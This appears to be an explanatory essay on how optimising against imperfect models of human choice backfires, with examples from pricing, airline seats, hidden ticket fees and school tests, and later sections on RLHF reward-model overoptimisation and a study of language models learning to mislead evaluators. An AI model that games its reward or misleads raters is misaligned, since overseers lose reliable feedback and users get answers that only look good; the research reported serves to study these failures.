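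Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, call the normal case "benign". They let the errors depend on the true values, and show that for options scoring above a high threshold m, the expected true value is about

m × (a + c) / (a + b + 2c)

where a is the variance of the true values, b is the variance of the errors, and c is the covariance between them. With a = b = 1 and c = 0, this is half of m, as in the table. The term a + c is the covariance between score and true value, so it is positive whenever a higher score predicts a higher value. If scores and values are jointly normal, a model that predicts at all is therefore also safe to optimise, however hard. The other three mechanisms break this link between prediction and optimisation.

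### Leaving the range of the data

Suppose a café wants to know how much sugar to put in its lemonade. A glass with s spoonfuls is truly worth s − 0.1s² to customers, but the café has only served glasses with between 0 and 2 spoonfuls. If the data cover that range evenly, the best-fitting straight line has a slope of 0.8. Within that range, the line explains 99.6 per cent of the variation in value and is never wrong by more than 0.07.

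| Spoonfuls | Value on the fitted line | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 1.7 | 1.6 |
| 5 | 4.1 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 8.1 | 0 |
| 15 | 12.1 | −7.5 |

The true optimum is 5 spoonfuls. An optimiser that can add up to 15 will add all 15 because the line keeps rising, and the result will be far worse than plain lemonade.

More data of the same kind would hardly help. With the straight line, a Bradley-Terry model predicts that 69 per cent of customers prefer 1 spoonful to none, while the true figure is 71 per cent. The café would need about 4,000 comparisons of these two glasses to have a good chance of detecting the difference. But a single customer who compared 15 spoonfuls with 5 would almost certainly reveal the error, because the model predicts that more than 99.9 per cent will choose the sweeter glass, when hardly anyone will.

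The obvious remedy is to collect new comparisons of the responses the system produces during optimisation. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) supports this by proving an upper bound on the error in RLHF. Part of the bound comes from the shift between the responses used to train the reward model and those the optimised system produces. That part depends on the reward model's training error and on a coverage coefficient, which reflects the mismatch between the two sets of responses. More data like the original training data can reduce the training error, but reducing the mismatch requires data closer to the optimised system's responses.

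Another remedy is to distrust scores far from the data. Liu and colleagues describe developers who average several reward models, or who subtract a penalty where the score is uncertain. If one model of the lemonade predicts 12 at 15 spoonfuls and another predicts −3, the disagreement is a reason to avoid that amount. But this works only if the models don't all share the same mistaken assumption. Ten models that all assume a straight line would give similar predictions at 15 spoonfuls, and all would be wrong.

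Extrapolation is harmless if the optimiser can't leave the range of the data, or if the pattern inside the range continues outside it. If a café never adds more than 2 spoonfuls, using the line still leads it to the right amount, which is 2.

### Heavy-tailed errors

Even within a familiar range, a model may make very large errors on a few options. Suppose the options' true values follow a standard normal curve, and the model scores them perfectly except that each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a glitch that adds 20 points to its score. The top-scoring option is worth 1.5 on average when there are 10 to choose from, and 2.3 when there are 100. With 1,000 options, there is a 63 per cent chance that at least one has the glitch, in which case a glitched option gets the top score. The average value of the top-scoring option falls to 1.4, so searching more options has made the result worse. Because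 the glitch is so rare, an ordinary test of the model's predictions might not include any options that have it.

With 10,000 options the average recovers a little, to 1.5, because about ten of them share the glitch and the best of those wins. There is no such recovery if larger and larger errors keep turning up as the search widens. Statisticians call a distribution heavy-tailed if large values become rare more slowly than any exponential curve. In symbols, for an error X,

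exp(tx) × P(X > x) → ∞ as x → ∞, for every t > 0

For example, if the chance of an error above x is 1/x³, an error above 10 is only eight times rarer than an error above 5. If errors follow a standard normal curve, it is nearly 40 million billion times rarer.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that extreme selection can be no better than picking at random. This happens when the errors are independent of the true values and have a heavy tail (in a slightly stronger sense than the one above), and the true values have a sufficiently lighter tail. As the score needed for selection rises, the expected true value of the selected options then returns to the average of all options. If the independent errors instead have a light enough tail, stronger selection raises the expected true value without limit, as long as the true values have no upper limit.

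Kwa and colleagues also show that the usual penalty in RLHF, based on the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the original language model, need not help when scores are heavy-tailed. Suppose the original model's chance of writing a response that scores above x is 1/x³. A new model could raise the chance of a score above 1,000 from one in a billion to one in 100. That adds 15 points to the average score, with a divergence of 0.15 nats (the unit of divergence when using natural logarithms). Raising the chance of a score above a million from one in a billion billion to one in 100,000 also adds 15 points, but with a divergence of only 0.0003 nats. If the original model's scores followed a standard normal distribution, the same gain would require at least 112 nats. If the extreme scores in the heavy-tailed case come from errors, the average score can rise without limit while the true value stays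 the same.

The theorem shows that such systems exist, but it doesn't show that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues also looked for heavy tails in two open reward models. Most of the score distributions looked close to normal, although one model's scores for random text were ambiguous. A search for text with unusually high scores found none that would justify the penalty for using it. Using the best text found 1 per cent of the time would add over 13 nats to the penalty and raise the average score by less than 0.03. They couldn't search every possible text, and light-tailed scores suggest, but don't prove, that the errors are light-tailed.

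Light tails are only reassuring if the errors are also independent of the true values. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, a model scores very good and very bad responses perfectly, but adds normally distributed noise with mean zero to the scores of middling ones, those within 1 point of the average. Strong selection then favours middling responses with lucky errors, because truly excellent ones are much rarer. However many responses the system searches, the winner's expected value never rises above 1. That is the limit, rather than the 0 given in the paper, because responses at the top of the middling range need the least luck. Kwa and colleagues suspect that this kind of dependence explains why AI researchers have measured overoptimisation even though reward models appear to be light-tailed.

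Heavy-tailed errors do no harm if the true values have an even heavier tail. El-Mhamdi and Hoang show that the score is then an excellent guide among the top options. This might apply to investments in start-ups, if a few companies' successes are larger than any forecasting error. Capping the score also rules out the result about the penalty, but a cap can itself be a mistake. Kwa and colleagues note that a stock-trading system with capped rewards would have no incentive to pursue enormous gains or avoid enormous losses.

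### When people respond

The discussion so far has assumed that people's values stay the same while the optimiser searches. In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas argued in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* that people change their behaviour when policy changes, so a model fitted under the old policy can fail under the new one. This argument is now called the Lucas critique. Lucas accepted that the large economic models of the time made good short-term forecasts, but said that simulations with them could give "no useful information" about the effects of different policies.

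One of his examples was the apparent trade-off between inflation and output. Suppose output rises half a per cent above its trend for every percentage point by which inflation exceeds what people expected. If inflation has fluctuated around 2 per cent for years, people expect 2 per cent, and in the data a year of 4 per cent inflation comes with output 1 per cent above trend. A government that trusts this relationship might set inflation at 6 per cent permanently, hoping to keep output 2 per cent above trend. Once people expect 6 per cent, output returns to its trend.

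Forecasters could miss the problem because they kept refitting their models and correcting for recent errors. This kept the next forecast accurate while the underlying relationship drifted, so a good forecasting record was no evidence that the relationship would hold after a policy change.

Users of an AI system could respond similarly. They may prefer confident answers because confident people are often right. If a system learns to sound confident about everything, its confidence no longer indicates whether an answer is right, and users who notice will stop preferring confident answers. The comparisons used to train the reward model would then record a preference that these users no longer have.

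The system may also change what people want. El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulated a recommender that shows a user 100 items. After each one, the user asks for something higher or lower on a scale, but their taste drifts towards what they have already seen. The researchers sampled 100,000 versions of the recommender, which differed in how far they moved after each reply, and scored them with a model that underestimated the drift. The scores had a correlation of 0.8 with the user's true satisfaction. Yet the version with the highest score had a predicted satisfaction of 61,099 and a true satisfaction of 986, while the best version had a true satisfaction of 56,539. They don't consider such a simple simulation compelling evidence about real recommenders, but it shows that a model can rank most options well and still fail at the top because its predictions of how people will react are wrong.

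This mechanism is harmless when the chosen option is too small a change for anyone to adapt to, such as one answer to one user. Lucas thought modellers could also predict larger responses if the government announced a clear rule and people understood it, because the modellers would then know what people expected.

### Choosing a product and searching for a text

A market researcher who compares a few dozen products mainly faces the optimizer's curse. With 30 products and the normal curves used earlier, the winner scores 2.9 on average but is worth only 1.4. The firm gets less than the score predicted, but still more than it would get on average by picking at random.

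Conjoint analysis also limits extrapolation. In the credit card study, the optimiser could select only fees and rebates that respondents had seen, so it couldn't select a fee ten times higher than any in the survey. It could still combine them in new ways, and might miss that a combination was unpleasant. The managers could read the winning design before launching it, and would probably notice if it was absurd. Product designers and airlines have still run into trouble with their own models, partly because customers and competitors respond to their decisions.

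A language model searches a much larger space. An answer of 100 tokens (words or pieces of words) from a vocabulary of 50,000 can take about 10^470 forms. Nobody has listed the features that can differ between these texts, so nobody can keep each feature within the range that raters have seen. A rare flaw in the reward model is also more likely to matter, because training scores many responses and reinforces those that score well, usually without anyone reading them first.

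The difference is smaller than the size of the space suggests, though, because a language model starts from fluent text and the penalty discourages it from moving far from there. Developers can also use a reward model more cautiously through what Liu and colleagues call best-of-N sampling, in which the system writes N answers and returns the one with the highest score. Picking from 16 answers by an ordinary language model is much closer to choosing among a few dozen products than to searching all possible texts. Liu and colleagues add that raising N makes it easier to find answers that exploit the reward model's errors.

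### Would gentler optimisation or a better model be enough?

Optimising gently is one possible response to all four mechanisms, and the penalty in RLHF is a way to do it. The ideal result of training multiplies the original probability of each response by exp(r/τ), where r is the response's score and a larger τ means a stronger penalty, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. With τ = 1, an extra 3 points make a response 20 times as likely relative to the others, and with τ = 0.5, about 400 times. Points that come from errors have the same effect as points that come from quality. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (Gans, 2026) finds that this process improves results when the reward is aligned with true quality, and can amplify the reward's faults when it is not.

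Optimising gently is unnecessary if values and errors are independent and normal. Half of the gain in score is then real however hard we optimise, so a weaker penalty always gives better results. In the lemonade example, optimising gently works if the café knows when to stop. Going from 2 spoonfuls to 4 raises the value from 1.6 to 2.4, but 8 spoonfuls bring it back to 1.6. The fitted line rises steadily, so the café can find the turning point only by asking customers to taste the new glasses. In the glitch example, searching 100 options is better than searching 10 or 1,000, but we can't tell that from the scores alone either.

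How much a more accurate model would help depends on how its errors are distributed. El-Mhamdi and Hoang calculated how selective an optimiser can safely be for a given correlation between score and true value. If errors have a thick tail, their rough rule is that a correlation of 0.9 justifies discarding only about the bottom half of the options. A correlation of 0.99 makes it safe to select the top 14 per cent, and selecting the top 1 per cent requires 0.99995. If errors are normally distributed, a correlation of 0.99 is enough to select roughly one option in 50 billion. The rule for thick tails can be too strict. In a simulation where true values also had a thick tail, though a thinner one than the errors, harm should have begun at one option in 256 under the rule, but it began only when selecting fewer than about one in four million.

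The same correlation can therefore be ample or far too low, depending on how the errors are distributed. A better model helps if it is more accurate for the options the optimiser will search. The café's line already has a correlation of 0.998 with the true values inside its range, and improving that figure would help less than tasting one glass with 15 spoonfuls. Greater accuracy about past choices doesn't help if people choose differently once they encounter the new system.

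Developers can combine the two replies by optimising a little, collecting fresh judgements of the new outputs, refitting the reward model and repeating. This works well for errors like the café's, which anyone who tastes the lemonade will notice. It does not correct errors that the raters share, such as a preference for confident wrong answers, and each round would move the system further towards those errors.

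## What happened when firms and schools optimised against their own models and tests?

Firms use choice models to decide what to sell and what to charge, and schools adapt their teaching to the tests used to judge them. Researchers have studied the consequences through calculations about product design, simulations of airline seats and prices, a field experiment on ticket fees, and school test scores. Some optimisers did well with a badly wrong model, while others started with a small error and made it much worse.

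### Choosing a product line

Two groups of researchers studied how a firm should choose a product line, the set of versions of a product that it sells together. Both used a conjoint survey about a new laptop bag for Timbuk2, in which more than 300 MBA students each compared 16 pairs of bags. The bags differed in price and in nine features, such as a handle or a phone holder. The problem was to choose five bags for Timbuk2 to sell against three rival bags.

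In *Optimizing Product Line Designs* (2005), Belloni, Freund and colleagues measured how much profit is lost when the part-worths contain random errors. They treated the survey's estimates as the true part-worths and added random errors of a realistic size. They then used several search methods to find the most profitable line under the distorted part-worths, and calculated what each line would earn under the true ones. For most methods, the lines earned 2 to 4 per cent less than those found with error-free data. The most thorough method tried 290,000 lines per run, and the lines it chose still earned 98 per cent of the maximum, while five bags picked at random earned 59 per cent.

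The most thorough search method exploited the distorted part-worths most, but its product lines also had the highest true earnings. This is the mild form of the optimizer's curse, in which the chosen option is worth less than predicted but is still a good choice.

Bertsimas and Mišić (2016), in *Robust Product Line Design*, cite a shortfall of 2 to 5 per cent reported in the 2008 version of this study. They calculated worst cases instead of averages and found much larger losses. Their calculations used all nine features and seven prices from $70 to $100, which gives 3,584 possible bags.

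They first tested what happens when a firm has the right type of model but the wrong parameter values. They fitted a logit model with eight groups of customers and found the product line with the highest predicted revenue, $67.02 per customer. They then drew 100 new samples from the same respondents, so that some people appeared more than once and others not at all, and refitted the model to each. Under the least favourable refitted model, the same line's predicted revenue was $51.60, 23 per cent less. With three groups, the worst-case drop was 11 per cent. Models with more groups can fit the data better, but their estimates depend more on who happened to answer the survey.

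Bertsimas and Mišić's remedy was robust optimisation, which chooses the product line with the highest revenue under the worst plausible model. For the model with eight groups, this raised worst-case revenue from $51.60 to $58.15 but slightly lowered the average across the 100 models.

They then considered uncertainty about the type of model. In a "first-choice" model, each respondent always buys the bag they value most. The alternatives were logit models with three or 12 groups of customers. The table shows each product line's revenue per customer under each model.

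| Line designed for | If first-choice is true | If 3-group logit is true | If 12-group logit is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-choice model | $72.82 | $55.74 | $56.39 |
| 3-group logit | $40.98 | $65.34 | $61.32 |
| 12-group logit | $48.49 | $62.93 | $65.80 |
| Worst case of all three | $63.69 | $63.43 | $63.38 |

The largest loss is 37 per cent, for a firm that designs for the three-group logit model and expects $65.34 but gets $40.98. The best strategy depends on the model. The first-choice line includes a bag with the same features as the most expensive rival, priced at $95 instead of $100. If customers always take the better deal, this discount wins all of the rival's customers. In a logit model it wins only some of them, and nine of the ten bags in the two logit lines cost $100.

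Part of each loss comes from an over-optimistic forecast rather than a bad choice of line. If the three-group logit model is true, the first-choice line earns 23 per cent less than the firm expected, but only 15 per cent less than the best line found for that model, which earns $65.34. If the first-choice model is true, the robust line earns 13 per cent less than the line designed for that model. Wang and Gutierrez (2022), in *Robust Product Line Design by Protecting the Downside While Minding the Upside*, compared protecting the worst case with limiting such missed opportunities. Neither approach was better in every respect, and they recommend weighing both.

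These losses are hypothetical. Every figure is calculated from the same survey answers, so the losses show how much the predictions of plausible models differ for the same bags, not how any of the lines would have sold. If the students overstated what they would pay, all three models would share the error and the robust line would not protect against it. Belloni and colleagues warn that their reassuring results may not hold if the part-worths are systematically biased. They add that the best lines all take a large market share, which would probably provoke rivals to respond.

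### Airline seats and the spiral-down effect

Airlines sell some seats at a discount and hold others back for passengers who will pay the full fare. The protection level is the number of seats they hold back. Littlewood's rule, a standard one, is to hold back another seat as long as the full fare times the chance of selling the seat at that fare exceeds the discount fare. If the full fare is 1 and the discount fare is 0.7, the airline holds back a seat when it has more than a 70 per cent chance of selling it at the full fare.

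The rule depends on a forecast of full-fare demand. *Models of the Spiral-Down Effect in Revenue Management* (Kleywegt, Cooper and Homem-de-Mello, 2004), which summarises work published in full in 2006, shows what can happen when the forecast ignores the effect of the airline's own decisions. In its example, a flight has 100 seats. The manager believes that, on average, 75 people want discount tickets and 75 others want full-fare tickets, so the rule holds back 70 seats. In fact, an average of 50 people will buy only discount tickets and 50 will buy only full-fare tickets. Another 50 are flexible and will take a discount ticket if they can get one and otherwise pay the full fare.

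The best protection level is 95 seats, because the flexible passengers then have to pay the full fare. With these numbers, holding back 95 seats brings in revenue equal to about 96.5 full fares per flight on average, compared with about 91 when the airline holds back 70. The wrong model therefore costs the airline about 6 per cent of its revenue at first.

The serious damage begins when the manager updates the forecast from ticket sales. When the discount tickets sell out, the airline can't sell more full-fare tickets than the number of seats it held back. If it holds back 70, it sells at most 70, and the manager never sees evidence that demand was higher. When sales fall short, the manager lowers the forecast, the airline releases more discount seats, and more of the flexible passengers buy them. In simulations of 2,000 flights, this updating reduced the number of seats held back from 100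 towards the worst possible value. An airline that holds back no seats earns revenue equal to about 71 full fares per flight, 26 per cent below the best result.

Better records would have prevented the collapse in this example. If the manager had counted everyone who asked for a full-fare ticket, including those who arrived after the seats had sold out, the count would have averaged 100 even with 70 seats held back. The manager's rule would then have set the number of seats to hold back at 95, the best level.

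Counting requests is not always enough, however. Suppose that everyone is flexible and an average of 100 people want the 100 seats. If the airline holds back 60 seats, the first 40 people buy discount tickets and an average of 60 ask for full-fare ones. The rule holds back slightly fewer seats than the average number of full-fare requests, because an unsold seat loses 0.7 while a seat sold too cheaply loses only 0.3. Next time it holds back about 55 seats, so an average of 55 people ask for full-fare tickets, and the rule then holds back 50. The data are complete and the forecast is accurate for each protection level, but the airline is moving away from the best policy, which is to charge everyone the full fare.

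Kleywegt and colleagues' evidence comes from mathematics and simulations, although they report that some practitioners already knew of the effect. It is also odd evidence against choice models, because the manager was not using one and instead treated full-fare demand as fixed. In a choice model, that demand depends on which tickets are on sale. Kalyan Talluri and Garrett van Ryzin had proposed such a model for airlines in 2001.

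### Setting prices with the wrong demand model

*On the (surprising) sufficiency of linear models for dynamic pricing* (Besbes and Zeevi, 2012) shows that repeatedly refitting a wrong model can lead to the right decision. A seller doesn't know how demand depends on price, and assumes that demand falls in a straight line as the price rises. The seller charges one price for a while and then a slightly different one, fits a straight line to the sales at those two prices, and moves to the price that the line implies is best. The seller then repeats this around the new price.

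Suppose the share of customers who buy at a price of p dollars is exp(−0.5p), a curve that flattens as the price rises. Revenue is then highest at $2. At $4, 13.5 per cent of customers buy, and the share is falling at a rate of 6.8 percentage points per dollar. A straight line fitted to that share and slope puts the best price at $3. A new line fitted at $3 gives $2.50, the next gives $2.25, and each further refit halves the remaining distance to $2.

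The last line still gives the wrong demand at most prices. It predicts that 74 per cent of customers would take the product for free, when all of them would. But at $2 it has the correct height and slope, so it shows whether a small price change would raise or lower revenue. The seller stops only when neither raising nor lowering the price would increase revenue, which happens at the true best price. Besbes and Zeevi prove that the method finds this price under fairly general conditions, including that customers' behaviour stays the same over time and that the demand curve doesn't bend too sharply.

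They also ran simulations with random variation in sales. After 1,000 periods, pricing with the linear model had earned 80 to 97 per cent of the maximum revenue when the true curve was exponential or logit, and 87 to 95 per cent when it was a straight line. Assuming the wrong shape therefore cost little revenue in most settings.

The method fails if the model is too rigid. If the seller correctly assumes that everyone would take the product for free, and estimates only the slope of the line, repeated refitting leads to a price of $1.39 and about 6 per cent less revenue than at $2. This happens because a line with a fixed starting point can't match both the height and the slope of the demand curve at the current price. With other demand curves, such a model can make the price swing indefinitely, and the seller might wrongly conclude that customers keep changing.

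Old data can also cause problems. Besbes and Zeevi simulated a seller who started at $4.50 and fitted each demand line to all past sales. After 10,000 periods, the price was most often around $2.75. Simulated sellers who used only their latest sales ended up close to $2, whatever their starting price.

Both the seller and the airline manager refitted a wrong model to new data. But the seller tried two prices and measured how sales responded, whereas the manager never compared protection levels. The manager's records therefore contained no direct evidence about the effect of holding back more seats, and the model assumed it had no effect on demand.

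### Hidden ticket fees

The airline and the seller were both trying to maximise revenue, and the only issue was whether their models helped. A firm can also get people to choose its product without serving them better. StubHub, a website where people resell event tickets, tested this in August 2015. Until then it had shown prices with all fees included. For about ten days it randomly assigned half its US visitors to a version that showed the fees, about 15 per cent of the ticket price, only at checkout.

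Blake, Moshary and colleagues (2020) report in *Price Salience and Product Choice* that StubHub visitors who saw the fees late were 14 per cent more likely to buy something, and revenue per visitor was 21 per cent higher. Buyers also chose more expensive tickets, spending 5 per cent more on average. The 5 per cent figure understates the change in what a given person would buy, because showing the fees late also attracted extra buyers, who probably chose cheaper seats.

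Many people changed their minds when the fees appeared. When the site hid fees until the final page, 18.5 per cent of the people who reached that page completed the purchase, compared with 33.4 per cent when it showed the full price from the start. But hiding the fees brought enough extra people to that page to raise total sales. Experience with the site weakened the effect only a little. Among people who had visited at least ten times, hiding the fees still raised revenue by 15 per cent.

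An earlier StubHub experiment found effects in the same direction. In 2012 the company showed full prices from the start for 33 of 99 Major League Soccer matches. Visitors were about 12 per cent less likely to buy tickets for those matches, although with so few matches that difference could be due to chance. They also chose tickets lower in the price range.

In 2015 StubHub randomly assigned visitors to see fees from the start or only at checkout, so the two groups should have valued the tickets equally. A choice model fitted to listed prices and purchases would still estimate a higher value in the group with hidden fees. Someone willing to pay $100 might choose a ticket listed at $100, discover at checkout that it costs $115, and buy it anyway. With full prices, the same person would have chosen a ticket that cost about $87 before fees. If StubHub used that model to decide which version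 of the site customers preferred, it would pick the one that made prices harder to compare.

Steve Tadelis, one of the researchers, says that "the harm to consumers is clear from our study" in *Massive experiment shows why ticket sellers hit you with last-second fees* (2021), a news release from the University of California, Berkeley. The researchers did not ask buyers whether they regretted their purchases, so his conclusion depends on the assumption that people choose better when they know the price, which is hard to dispute for a compulsory fee. Buyers who had seen hidden fees were 3 per cent less likely to stop using StubHub over the next year, which seems to count against his conclusion. But StubHub moved the whole site to hidden fees after the experiment, so the other group soon faced them too.

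StubHub's managers had no commercial reason to reverse the change, and sellers adapted by listing better seats. Pressure to show full prices came from regulators. According to the Berkeley release, Canada's Competition Bureau fined Ticketmaster $4 million in 2019 for misleading customers by adding fees late in the purchase.

### Adaptive comparative judgement

Some examiners have judges compare essays in pairs, then use Thurstone's method to place the essays on a scale. This approach, called comparative judgement, takes many comparisons. Adaptive comparative judgement is meant to reduce the number by using the results so far to pair essays of similar quality, since comparing an excellent essay with a poor one adds little information.

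Examiners assess the result with a reliability statistic, which estimates the share of variation in scores that reflects real differences between essays, with 1 meaning all of it. Adaptive studies reported very high values from relatively few comparisons. But *The reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgment* (Bramley and Wheadon, 2015) showed by simulation that the statistic can exceed 0.8 even when the judgements are random.

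Suppose eight essays are equally good, and judges choose between them by tossing a coin. After the first round, four essays have won and four have lost. If the algorithm then compares winners only with winners and losers only with losers, no later comparison can correct the luck of the first round. The winners have won every comparison with the losers, so the Bradley-Terry model estimates an infinite gap between the two groups. Real algorithms allow some comparisons between the groups, which keeps the gap finite, but it can still be much too large. The reliability statistic then counts this exaggerated spread as real differences in quality.

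Vitello and Bramley (2017), in *The effect of adaptivity on the reliability coefficient in comparative judgement*, tested how choosing pairs adaptively affects reported reliability, using real essays from GCSE English, an exam that pupils in England take at 16. The adaptive method had a reported reliability of 0.97. To check this, they had judges compare every possible pair from a subset of the essays, which removed the algorithm's influence on the pairings, and the corrected reliability was 0.84. A separate study that did not choose pairs adaptively had a reliability of 0.72.

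About half of the apparent improvement from 0.72 to 0.97 therefore remained after the check. Even that may not mean better marking, because the scores from the non-adaptive study agreed slightly more closely with other measures of the pupils. The algorithm's designers inflated the statistic unintentionally. They chose comparisons to make the scores more precise, then measured precision with a formula that did not account for this selection.

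Besides adaptive pairing, differences in judges' standards can also make the statistic too high, according to earlier research cited by Crompvoets, Béguin and Sijtsma in *On the Bias and Stability of the Results of Comparative Judgment*. A high value therefore does not guarantee that the judges agree about what makes an essay good.

### Test-score inflation

Schools often try to raise test scores because the results can affect their funding, reputation or staff, whereas nobody in the essay studies was trying to raise the statistic. The education researcher Daniel Koretz has studied whether pupils learn as much as their rising scores indicate.

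Koretz compares a test to an opinion poll, because both use a small sample to estimate something much larger. A vocabulary test might include 40 words to estimate how many thousands of words a pupil knows. If a teacher finds out the 40 words and teaches them, the pupils' scores will rise a lot but their vocabularies will hardly grow. Teachers rarely know the exact questions, but they can learn which topics and formats come up every year and concentrate on those.

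Researchers check for this with an audit test, which covers similar material but whose results have little or no effect on the school. In 1991 Koretz and colleagues reported such a check in a large American school district. In 1986, the last year of the district's old test, its third-graders scored about half a school year above the national average in mathematics. The district changed tests in 1987, and scores fell by about half a school year, then climbed back over the next three years. In 1990 the researchers gave the old test to a random sample of classes, and these pupils scored about half a school year below the pupils of 1986.

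Pupils in 1990 did well only on the test their teachers were preparing them for, although the district's official results appeared to show recovery and improvement after 1987. Scores can rise this way without cheating or any change in how much mathematics the pupils know overall.

A second comparison came from Kentucky, which in the 1990s rewarded or penalised schools according to their results on a new state test. Koretz and Sheila Barron compared these results with the state's scores on the National Assessment of Educational Progress, a federal test that carries no consequences for individual schools. In fourth-grade reading, state scores rose by about three-quarters of a standard deviation in two years, while federal scores did not rise. In mathematics, state scores rose about four times as much as federal ones.

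Some of the gap could come from pupils learning material that only the state test covered. That is unlikely to explain all of it, because the two tests had similar aims and pupils rarely improve so much in two years. The mathematics results also suggest that the pressure on schools did some good, because federal scores rose about a quarter as much as state scores even though schools had no reason to target the federal test.

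### Which safeguards worked?

Robust design helps when the analyst's list of models includes one that is close to the truth. It reduced the loss from choosing the wrong type of customer model for the laptop bags. It would not have helped the airline if every model on the manager's list had treated full-fare demand as fixed.

Small steps and fresh data worked for Besbes and Zeevi's seller, but the airline had both and still failed. The airline could have copied the seller by holding back 60 seats on some flights and 70 on others, then comparing total revenue. In Kleywegt and colleagues' example, the first group would earn about 88 full fares per flight and the second about 91. Nearly every flight would sell out, so a handful of flights could show the manager that holding back more seats was better, even without a correct model of the passengers.

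Field trials also protect a firm from its own model's errors, because customers can refuse what the model recommends. Marriott's Courtyard chain started small, so real guests could have exposed a bad design while it was still cheap to fix. StubHub's trial was larger and better controlled than most, and it correctly measured how much hidden fees would earn. But it could not protect buyers, because StubHub judged the result by how much they spent. Asking buyers a week later whether they would buy the same ticket again at the full price would have been a better test of whether the change served them.

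Audits found the inflated figures in essay marking and in schools because they used comparisons or questions that nobody had optimised against. These checks lose that advantage once people start optimising against them too. The school district's new test was a fair check on the old one in 1987, when teachers had not yet prepared pupils for it, but by 1990 its scores were inflated too.

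## What happened when AI systems were optimised against models of human choice?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) has made language models far more useful to the people who rate them. When developers optimised too hard, or relied on ratings that missed something important, it also produced systems that scored higher without serving people better.

### Early success and current practice

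The best-known early result is InstructGPT, which OpenAI built from its language model GPT-3. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how 40 contractors wrote example answers and ranked the models' answers to other prompts. OpenAI trained a reward model on rankings for 33,000 prompts, then trained the language model to score highly on it.

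The contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT to a GPT-3 of the same size 85 per cent of the time. They even preferred a version with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) to the full GPT-3 with 175 billion. Some of the gain came from the example answers rather than the reward model, but InstructGPT still won 73 per cent of comparisons with a baseline trained only on examples.

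Contractors who had supplied no training data preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate as those who had, so the reward model had learned more than the habits of particular raters. InstructGPT also made up information less often than GPT-3 on tasks where the answer should have relied only on a supplied text (21 per cent of the time, compared with 41 per cent). It still accepted false premises and gave long, hedging answers to simple questions. Ouyang and colleagues also stress that it learned the preferences of a specific group, mostly their contractors and researchers.

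Developers have kept this sequence but changed where the rewards come from. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) still describes RLHF as the dominant way to align language models with what users intend. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company first trains on ideal responses written by people or existing models, then uses reinforcement learning with several reward signals, such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open training recipe, includes an RLHF stage but uses a publicly available reward model instead of collecting new human judgements. For mathematics and programming, many developers now base rewards on checks that a program can run.

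### Overoptimisation against a "gold" model

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how far developers can optimise a reward model's score before the results get worse. Paying people to judge every output would have cost too much, so the study used a large reward model as the judge instead.

1. The researchers chose a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the "gold" model and defined its score as the true quality of an answer.
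2. The gold model judged 100,000 pairs of answers, always preferring the one it scored higher.
3. The researchers trained smaller "proxy" reward models on these judgements, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters.
4. They optimised a language model against each proxy and tracked both scores. They used either reinforcement learning or best-of-N sampling.

The proxy score kept rising, but the gold score rose and then fell. Gao and colleagues fitted a curve to the gold score for each method:

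Best-of-N: gold score = d × (α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: gold score = d × (α − β log d)

Here d is the square root of the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the optimised model and the original one, and the original model's average score is set to zero. The constant α reflects how quickly the score improves at first, and β reflects how strongly overoptimisation counteracts that improvement.

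With best-of-N, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. If α is 1 and β is 0.25, the peak is at d = 2, a divergence of 4 nats, which corresponds to choosing the best of about 150 answers. Choosing the best of 60,000 would lose about a third of the gain at the peak. Gao and colleagues proposed the best-of-N formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and it later predicted the results for up to 60,000.

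Larger proxies and more comparisons gave better gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies did little better than guessing. A larger language model started out better and so gained less from the training, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence. This is mildly reassuring for anyone who expects stronger models to exploit a given reward model faster, although the researchers tried only two sizes.

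Human inconsistency can't explain these declines, because the gold model's judgements were always consistent. Gao and colleagues attribute the declines mainly to answers that differed from those in the proxy's training data. Perfectly consistent raters would therefore not prevent overoptimisation.

The design also doesn't account for errors in the gold model. If people prefer answers that only appear to meet their needs, a gold model trained on their choices will score those answers highly, and they will count as successes in the experiment. Gao and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that reward models may resemble each other more than they resemble people. They also advise caution in applying the curves to more capable systems, because the language models they tested were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately.

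### Training without a separate reward model

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) does not use a separate reward model that could be exploited. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) tested whether this avoids overoptimisation. They trained models of three sizes to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO and two related methods with seven strengths of penalty for diverging from the original model. GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with those in the data set.

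With all three methods, win rates rose and then fell as the models moved further from the original. Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted this pattern well. With weaker penalties, most models performed best after seeing only a quarter of the data. The smallest models deteriorated almost at once. The largest showed little or no decline when trained with IPO, a method that aims for a fixed gap between the two answers instead of an ever wider one.

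A model trained with DPO can also serve as a reward model, because the probabilities it assigns imply a score for each answer. Among models of the same size, Rafailov and colleagues found no clear relationship between how accurately these scores predicted preferences and how good the models' summaries were. Developers who choose between two versions of a model by their accuracy on held-out comparisons may therefore pick the worse one.

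### Approval without correctness

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, used human evaluators to test whether optimisation misleads people, which the experiments with gold models and GPT-4 as judge do not show. In one task, a language model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice, and evaluators had three minutes to check the answer against the passage. In the other, the model wrote a program, and evaluators had ten minutes to test it. Evaluators earned more for correct judgements.

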